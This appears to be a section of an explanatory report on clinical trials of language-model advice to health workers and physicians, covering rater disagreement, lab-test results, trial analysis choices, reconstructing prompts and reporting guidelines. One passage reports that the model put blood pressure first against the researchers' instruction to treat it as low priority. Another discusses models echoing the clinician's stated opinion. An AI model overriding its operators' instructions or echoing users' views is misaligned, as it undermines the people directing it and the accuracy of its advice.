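A direct comparison of the plans gave a similar result. Among the drafts, 81% included a drug that the physician did not prescribe, and 66% omitted one that the physician did. These shares were only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points lower in the revised plans, although health workers had changed their prescriptions in more than half of visits.

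### Academic reviewers and on-site physicians

Three academic physicians with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine reviewed the notes of 59 patients, two reviewers for each patient. They received both of the health worker's plans, without knowing which was which, along with the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. The table compares their ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same patients:

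| Problem in the plan | Academic reviewers: drafts | Change (points) | On-site physicians: drafts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 | 90.5% | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 | 47.1% | −6.5 |

The academic reviewers found statistically significant changes on all three measures, while the on-site physicians found none. But with 59 patients, the 3.6-point reduction in errors that the physicians found is compatible with a true change between a 13-point reduction and a 6-point increase. The 12-point gap between the two groups of raters is also uncertain, ranging from roughly −1 to 25 points if their ratings are treated as independent.

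The raters disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. Academic reviewers chose the revised plan 25 points more often than the draft, while on-site physicians chose the draft 7 points more often. By the same rough calculation, this 32-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The raters also disagreed about individual patients. Agreement between the physician and either academic reviewer on whether a plan would cause short-term harm was barely better than chance (kappa 0.06 and 0.03).

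### Why did the raters disagree?

When Abaluck and colleagues looked through the cases, the difference seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback had led health workers to change these patients' plans, and the academic reviewers expected more benefit from the changes than the on-site physicians did.

The academic reviewers' greater training may have made them more aware of the long-term risks of high blood pressure. Alternatively, the on-site physicians may have learned something by talking to the patient, such as whether the patient was likely to keep taking tablets for years. They may also have given more weight to the problem that had brought the patient to the clinic. We can't tell from the study who was right, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans and so researchers couldn't compare how patients fared under each plan.

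The researchers had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and address it only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. In the naproxen example, the model put blood pressure first anyway. Much of the benefit that the academic reviewers saw may therefore have come from advice that went against the researchers' instructions.

Facts missing from the health worker's notes can explain only part of the disagreement, because the academic reviewers also had the physician's notes and the test results. They still lacked whatever the physician had noticed but not written down.

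The revised notes may only read better. The academic reviewers saw only text, and a plan with more instructions can look more careful even if it doesn't help the patient. But GPT-5 also saw only text, and it found no significant improvement when it rated the harm from the plans for the 450 patients. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because GPT-5 found short-term harm in 96% of the drafts, so its ratings may have been too strict to detect modest improvements. Rewriting both notes in the same style before the review, as described in the previous section, would have been a better test.

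The choice of patients also affects the comparison. Abaluck and colleagues selected the 59 because the on-site physician had rated the draft as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. This helps explain why physicians found errors in 93% of these drafts, compared with 64% of all drafts. The average change in the physicians' ratings also partly depends on how many patients with large improvements or large declines entered the sample. The result for all 450 patients doesn't have this problem, but nobody knows what the academic reviewers would have concluded about the other patients.

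Imperfect blinding is a less likely reason for the physicians' low ratings. The physicians correctly guessed which plan had followed the feedback 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They tended to rate the plan they believed was revised more favourably, so any bias would have made the feedback look better. Adjusting for their guesses reduced their slight preference for the revised plans from 2.8 to 0.6 points. This adjustment may go too far, since a physician might guess that a plan is the revised one because it is better. The check covered only the on-site physicians, so it can't show whether the academic reviewers recognised and favoured the revised plans.

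### Laboratory tests

The laboratory tests provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. They covered malaria in all patients, urinary tract infection in girls and women aged seven or older, and anaemia in adults. Patients without relevant symptoms counted as not having the condition unless a test ordered by the physician showed otherwise.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
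|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Of these, test requested in the draft | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| In the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| In the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition, test requested in the draft | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| In the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| In the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The revised plans contained 38 more tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia than the drafts, but identified only two more patients with either condition. Of the 24 extra anaemia tests, one would have been positive. Testing 24 eligible adults at random would have found two or three cases, so the feedback does not seem to have directed tests to the right patients, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

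The revised plans contained 22 fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so there were many such tests to remove. In the 491 later visits, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance.

For one patient with malaria, the health worker's draft plan included a test and a malaria drug. The model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the revised plan and kept the drug.

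A test can be justified even if its result is negative, so Abaluck and colleagues also compared the health workers' requests with the physicians'. Again, the feedback led health workers to request fewer malaria tests that the physician had not ordered, but more such tests for the other two conditions. It also led them to miss slightly fewer of the anaemia tests that the physician had ordered.

Better testing would matter most if it led to better treatment. Under the draft plans, treatment would have been wrong in 7.4% of the patient-and-condition pairs the researchers checked. The revised plans reduced this by 0.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most health workers had already made treatment conditional on a positive test, so there was little unnecessary treatment to prevent.

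The tests also show that the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard. They ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the health workers did in their drafts. But the physicians knew the test results when they rated the plans, so their ratings are more reliable than their initial test orders.

### Which recommendations did health workers follow?

To find out why so many changes produced so little improvement, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the feedback into individual recommendations. GPT-5 then classified each one by whether following it would move the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it, and by whether the health worker had followed it.

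The feedback contained an average of 3.8 recommended changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% had no clear direction. Health workers followed 34% of the recommended changes. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

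Even this small advantage came largely from ignoring recommendations with no clear direction. The published counts imply the following rates:

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it brought the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
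| All | 37% | 34% |

Health workers were fairly good at choosing which recommendations to follow on prescriptions and advice, but not on tests. The overall difference is only 3 points partly because more than a third of the helpful recommendations concerned symptoms and examination findings, which health workers rarely acted on. A hospital that relies on clinicians to filter out bad advice would need to check how well they do so for each kind of decision.

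These figures depend on GPT-5's classification. Preliminary results in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) showed 2.8 recommended changes per patient instead of 3.8. A recommendation that departs from the physician's plan is also not always wrong. An anaemia test that the physician failed to order would count as moving the plan away from the physician's, even if the patient had anaemia.

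### Replacing the input to test the advice

The model can give poor advice because the health worker's note is incomplete or wrong. If the note omits a fever, for example, the model is less likely to suggest an infection. To test whether better information would change the advice, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the symptoms and examination findings in each health worker's draft with the physician's, but kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They then sent the revised notes to the model with the original instructions and classified its recommendations as before.

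| Recommended changes per patient | With the health worker's findings | With the physician's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Tests: closer to the physician's plan | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tests: further away | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Prescriptions: closer | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Prescriptions: further away | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| All: closer | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| All: further away | 1.32 | 1.25 |

Only the two changes in recommendations about tests were statistically significant. More than one recommendation per patient still moved the plan away, although most of these should have disappeared if incomplete notes had been the main problem. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, so the test can't prove that the model's reasoning caused the remaining problem.

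Even the improvement in recommendations about tests may not be entirely due to better information. A physician who suspects a urinary tract infection asks about pain when urinating and records the answer, so the findings partly reflect what the physician already suspects. Giving the model these findings could move its advice towards the physician's plan for that reason alone.

This experiment changes the patient's facts and keeps the clinician's opinion, whereas Lopez and colleagues measured echo by keeping the facts and adding an opinion. Sending the model the same findings without the health worker's diagnosis and plan would show whether the draft had steered the model towards the health worker's mistakes.

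### Conclusions of the researchers

Abaluck and colleagues think that current models can modestly improve some aspects of care, but that evaluations should not rely on chart review alone. Their preprint, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, describes "a gap between chart-based reviews and real-world clinical relevance". In the World Bank's version, they conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, listed no reviews or replies for this one in March 2026.

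Evidence from two clinics can't support so broad a conclusion about public health. Sautmann and colleagues point out that the health workers were better trained than average, that they knew nobody would carry out their plans, and that the study took place outside the malaria season. The patients were also unusual for these workers, who would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. But the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues is consistent with the warning about chart review. Experts rated the written diagnoses and plans more highly with AI Consult, while treatment failures did not fall significantly.

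## What can be concluded when nobody recorded what the clinician entered?

Even in a supervised experiment, clinicians may not enter what the protocol specifies. In Everett and colleagues' Tool to Teammate trial, a member of the research team began every session by showing physicians how to copy and paste text into the AI system, then stayed to help. Six physicians in the AI-second group still didn't follow the instructions, for instance by pasting the case without their own answers.

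### Analysing physicians as assigned or as they behaved

The decision made a visible difference to one result, the average time physicians spent on each case:

| | AI-first group | AI-second group | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 physicians | 631 seconds | 688 seconds | 57 seconds | 0.11 |
| Without the six | 631 seconds | 723 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.016 |

The top row is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group. The bottom row is a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the instructions. Everett and colleagues used intention-to-treat for their main results and added the per-protocol analysis after the trial.

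Removing the six physicians raised the AI-second average by 35 seconds, so they must have been faster than the rest of their group. If they completed about 20 of the group's 146 cases, which would be their share at the average pace, they took around 470 seconds per case. Skipping a step may have saved them time, but they may also have been people who hurry. The AI-first group presumably included hurried physicians too, who stayed in the comparison. The 92-second difference could therefore partly reflect the removal of fast workers from only one group, and its lower p-value doesn't make it the better estimate.

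A hospital considering the AI-second procedure needs the analysis by assignment, because its own doctors will skip steps too. A researcher who wants to know how pasted opinions affect the advice needs more than this analysis, because the difference between the groups understates the effect of pasting if some physicians never paste their opinions.

Researchers can correct for this without excluding anyone. Suppose pasting an opinion lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and 14% of the physicians told to paste one don't (the same share as six of 43). The groups as assigned will then differ by only 0.86 × 4 ≈ 3.4 points. Dividing 3.4 by 0.86 gives the 4-point effect among physicians who follow the instruction. This works only if nobody in the other group pastes an opinion and the instruction affects accuracy only by getting physicians to paste one. The Tool to Teammate trial doesn't meet the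 second condition, because the AI-second group also worked through each case alone before using the AI.

### Limits when some initial opinions are missing

Outside experiments, the initial opinion is often missing too. In a hypothetical clinic with 200 consultations, 120 records include the clinician's opinion before seeing the advice. In 18 of those, the clinician switched from a different opinion to the advice. The other 80 records have no initial opinion, but in 60 of them the final decision matches the advice.

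None of those 60 clinicians may have moved to the advice, or all of them may have. The other 20 can't have adopted it, because their final decisions differ from it. The share of all decisions that moved to the advice is therefore at least 18 ÷ 200 = 9% and at most (18 + 60) ÷ 200 = 39%. In general, if m is the number of recorded moves, k the number of matching decisions without a recorded opinion and N the number of consultations,

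smallest share = m ÷ N

largest share = (m + k) ÷ N

These limits exist because some opinions weren't recorded. Recording more opinions would narrow the range, but collecting more consultations with the same gaps would not. If nobody had recorded any opinions and 150 of the 200 decisions matched the advice, the limits would be 0% and 75%. The limits for randomly displayed advice have a different cause and remain even when every opinion is recorded.

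An estimate of 15% for the whole clinic (18 of 120) assumes that the 80 clinicians with no recorded opinion behaved like the 120 with one, and they may not have. Moves to the advice would be more common among the 80 if clinicians write down an opinion mainly when they are sure of it, or if writing it down makes them more reluctant to change it. The true figure could also be lower than 15%, for example if clinicians skip the entry in routine cases where they and the system would agree anyway.

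The edit history can provide better evidence than an assumption. If it shows that 40 of the 60 matching decisions were already in the record before the advice appeared, at most 20 can have changed to match the advice, and the upper limit falls from 39% to (18 + 20) ÷ 200 = 19%. Allowing for random variation, the range for similar consultations in general would be roughly 5% to 24%.

Errors in the edit history can make the upper limit too high or too low. Some clinicians at Penda Health wrote up their visits late, so decisions they had made before the advice would appear to come after it. This makes the upper limit too high, but still valid. If a clinician had read the same advice on a personal phone before typing the decision, the history would wrongly show that the clinician decided before seeing the advice, and the upper limit could be too low.

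The limits also count every move to the advice as influence. If some of the 18 clinicians would have changed their minds on a second look even without the advice, the true influence could be below 9%. The limits leave out other kinds of influence, such as a partial move towards the advice or reassurance that stops a clinician from reconsidering.

### Reconstructing what the system received

Knowing the initial opinion doesn't reveal whether the system had it too. Suppose a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the AI's advice names the same condition. The hospital kept the advice but not the text that produced it. An investigator might proceed as follows:

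1. Use the audit log to put the events in order: each edit to the note, the request to the AI system, the moment the advice appeared and any later edits.
2. Recover the last draft that the software saved before the request. The final note won't do, because the doctor may have added the embolism after reading the advice.
3. Find out from the software's settings which fields it sends to the model. If it sends the whole note, the draft answers the question. If the doctor typed or pasted text into a chat window, the draft shows only what the doctor could have entered.
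4. Run the archived system many times with the patient's facts alone, and many times with the suspected input added.

The last step uses the same comparison as the measurement of echo, but here the purpose is to work backwards from the advice to the input. Suppose the system names a pulmonary embolism in 10% of runs without the doctor's suspicion and in 80% of runs with it. If doctors at this hospital include their suspicion about half the time, the probability that this doctor did so is

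(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

If the system names the embolism in 70% of runs without the suspicion and 90% with it, the same calculation gives a 56% probability that the clinician entered the suspicion, hardly more than the 50% the investigator started with. But not knowing what the clinician entered also matters less here, because the system would probably have named the embolism without the suspicion.

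Reruns can be more useful for a group of cases than for one. Suppose that the doctor's suspected diagnosis appears in the stored advice in 78% of 200 consultations. In reruns of the same cases, it appears 50% of the time without the suspicion and 90% with it. The stored advice is then a mixture of the two kinds, and

share with clinician input = (78% − 50%) ÷ (90% − 50%) = 70%

The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, even if the rerun rates are exact. The estimate doesn't show which consultations make up the 70% or whether the advice changed anyone's decision.

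### Why a rerun may not match the original

Language models can give different answers to the same text. Everett and colleagues saw this when different physicians entered the same vignette. A simulation in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on four emergency cases. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1 increased the average number of different diagnoses across repeated runs from 4.5 to about 26. A single rerun that differs from the stored advice is therefore no evidence that the input was different. If nobody recorded the temperature, even many reruns may produce the wrong range of answers.

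The model the clinician used may no longer exist. Ko and colleagues point out that "GPT-4" has referred to several versions with different performance, and that suppliers often update models without a public list of changes. A chat website may also add hidden instructions or a web search that a direct connection to the same model lacks. Substituting a newer model is risky because the configurations that Lopez and colleagues tested differed widely in how strongly they echoed the same opinions.

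Prompts also get lost. A request usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text. A hospital may revise these instructions many times, and a rerun with the current ones could exaggerate or hide echo. The REFINE checklist for research on AI models includes a version history of prompts, which would let an investigator find the one in use on a given day.

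An investigator can test a rebuilt system on cases where the clinician's input is known. If it can't reproduce the stored advice in those cases about as often as the original system would have given the same advice again for the same input, its results for cases with unknown input deserve little trust.

### A design with three groups

Researchers who plan ahead can avoid most of this work. They can have every clinician record an initial opinion, which the software stores and locks, and then assign each case at random to one of three groups:

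- Second look only: the clinician reconsiders the case without advice.
- Independent advice: the software sends the model only the patient's facts.
- Input-informed advice: the software sends the facts and the clinician's opinion.

Everyone then makes a final decision, and graders who don't know the groups assess it. Here are invented results for 100 patients in each group, 60 of whom received a correct initial diagnosis:

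| | Second look only | Independent advice | Input-informed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first and still right | 56 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 6 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 70% |

Independent advice raises accuracy by 74 − 62 = 12 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a gain of 14 points, because accuracy rises from 60% to 62% on a second look alone. Giving the model the clinician's opinion lowers accuracy by 74 − 70 = 4 points, although input-informed advice is still 8 points better than no advice.

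The clinicians' initial opinions help explain the 4-point drop in accuracy. With input-informed advice, clinicians kept two more of their right diagnoses but corrected six fewer of their wrong ones. This would be expected if the model tends to repeat what it receives. With a different system or more expert clinicians, the clinician's input could improve accuracy instead.

The Tool to Teammate trial could not separate these effects because its two groups differed both in when the physician saw the advice and in what the AI had received. In the three-group design, clinicians in every group type the same thing at the same point, and the software controls whether the model receives it, so the design doesn't rely on clinicians following pasting instructions. The two kinds of advice should also have the same length and layout. Otherwise, the 4 points could include the effect of, for example, a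 longer answer that compares the clinician's ideas with the model's.

The negative effect of clinician input is much harder to detect than the benefit of advice. For an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference, researchers would need about 230 decisions per group. For the 4-point difference, they would need about 2,000, and more if each clinician contributes many decisions. The Tool to Teammate trial analysed 254 cases in total and aimed to detect a 10-point difference.

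Clinicians in the second-look group might also consult a chatbot, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. Researchers can limit this in a supervised session. They can do little to limit it in a busy clinic, but they could ask clinicians about it after each case. Because everyone in the study commits to an opinion first, the design may underestimate how much advice influences clinicians who don't. Random assignment also means that if the stored opinions were lost, researchers could still compare final accuracy fairly, though they could no longer separate kept diagnoses from corrected ones.

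### What to store, and when

Most of the necessary information exists for a moment in every consultation, and the software only has to save it before something overwrites it:

| Moment | What to store |
|---|---|
| Before the request | The clinician's opinion, if there is one, and the note as it stands |
| When the software sends the request | The complete text, including the system prompt; the model's exact version and settings; the means of access |
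| When the model answers | The full answer, before any software shortens or reformats it |
| When the advice appears | What was on the screen, or a note that the system hid the advice |
| After the advice | Every change to the decision, not only the last one |
| During the analysis | The version and instructions of any program that extracts or grades the text |

Each entry needs a time from the same clock, because two clocks that differ by a minute can reverse the recorded order of an opinion and an alert. The time the clinician opened the advice is more useful than the time the system produced it.

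The stored text contains patient data, so it has to remain in a protected system. Ko and colleagues note that the public ChatGPT website doesn't comply with US rules on health data, and a hospital has no record of what its doctors type there. A hospital that doesn't keep full prompts could use a yes-or-no field to record whether each request included the clinician's opinion. That would distinguish independent advice from advice informed by the clinician's input, although it would not allow a rerun.

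### What the reporting guidelines require

Several reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a published study should contain, cover the handling of input. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present CONSORT-AI, the guideline for randomised trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It requires trial reports to state the system's version, how the researchers acquired and selected the input, what they did about poor or missing input, and what part people played in handling the input. Liu and colleagues explain that without this last item, readers may be unable to tell whether an error came from the AI or from a user who departed from the procedure. Reports should also describe any difference between how clinicians were meant to use the output and how they actually used it.

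DECIDE-AI comes closer to measuring influence. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it for small early studies in real clinics and presented it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It covers how users enter the input, when they use the system and how closely they follow the intended procedure. It also requires researchers to report how often users agreed with the system and, if applicable, any cases in which users changed their minds because of it. Researchers can hardly report such changes without knowing what the users thought before.

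Two guidelines from 2025 add details that matter for reruns. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask for the prompts, the settings and, for models that are not openly available, the date of use. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (CHART), ask for all prompts and answers and for whether each prompt had its own chat session. Reporting the sessions would reveal one of the departures in the Tool to Teammate trial, where some physicians continued an old conversation, but CHART was not written for randomised trials. For programs that extract data from notes, *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* (2026) sets out 29 minimum requirements.

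*CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the general guideline for randomised trials, requires authors to explain how they handled missing data and to separate planned analyses from later ones. It also asks for the number of people in each group who received the intended treatment. In a trial like Tool to Teammate, that would include how many clinicians pasted what they were supposed to into the AI system.

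Recent trials mostly fall short. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine, published between 2022 and April 2026, against CONSORT-AI:

| Requirement | Reports that met it in full |
|---|---|
| How the researchers acquired and selected the input | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| How they handled poor or missing input | 0 of 72 |
| People's role in handling the input, and the expertise they needed | 25 of 74 (34%) |
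| Version of the AI system | 17 of 74 (23%) |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 35 of 68 (51%) |

Six of the 14 trials of clinical decision support fully described people's role in handling the input. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt. The problem is not new or specific to language models. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, a review of 35 trials, also lists input data as one of three main gaps in reporting.

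Ko and colleagues broke each requirement into several questions, and a report met the requirement only if it answered all of them. With partial credit, the average report answered 69% of the questions about people's role and 46% of those about acquiring and selecting the input, but only 5% of those about poor or missing input.

Some of the requirements also fit language models badly. The developers of CONSORT-AI had in mind data such as scans, whose quality researchers can check in advance. In all but one of the 74 reports, the AI was a language model that received text people wrote during the trial. Ko and colleagues therefore propose that reports state whether users typed freely, filled in a template or had a clinician enter the text for them, and what the software added or removed before the model received the text.

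A report could meet all these requirements and still leave out how often the system had the clinician's opinion before it gave advice. Trial reports could add how many cases there were in which the system had received that opinion, how many in which it had not, and how many in which nobody knows. Readers could then work out how much the unknown cases might change the result.
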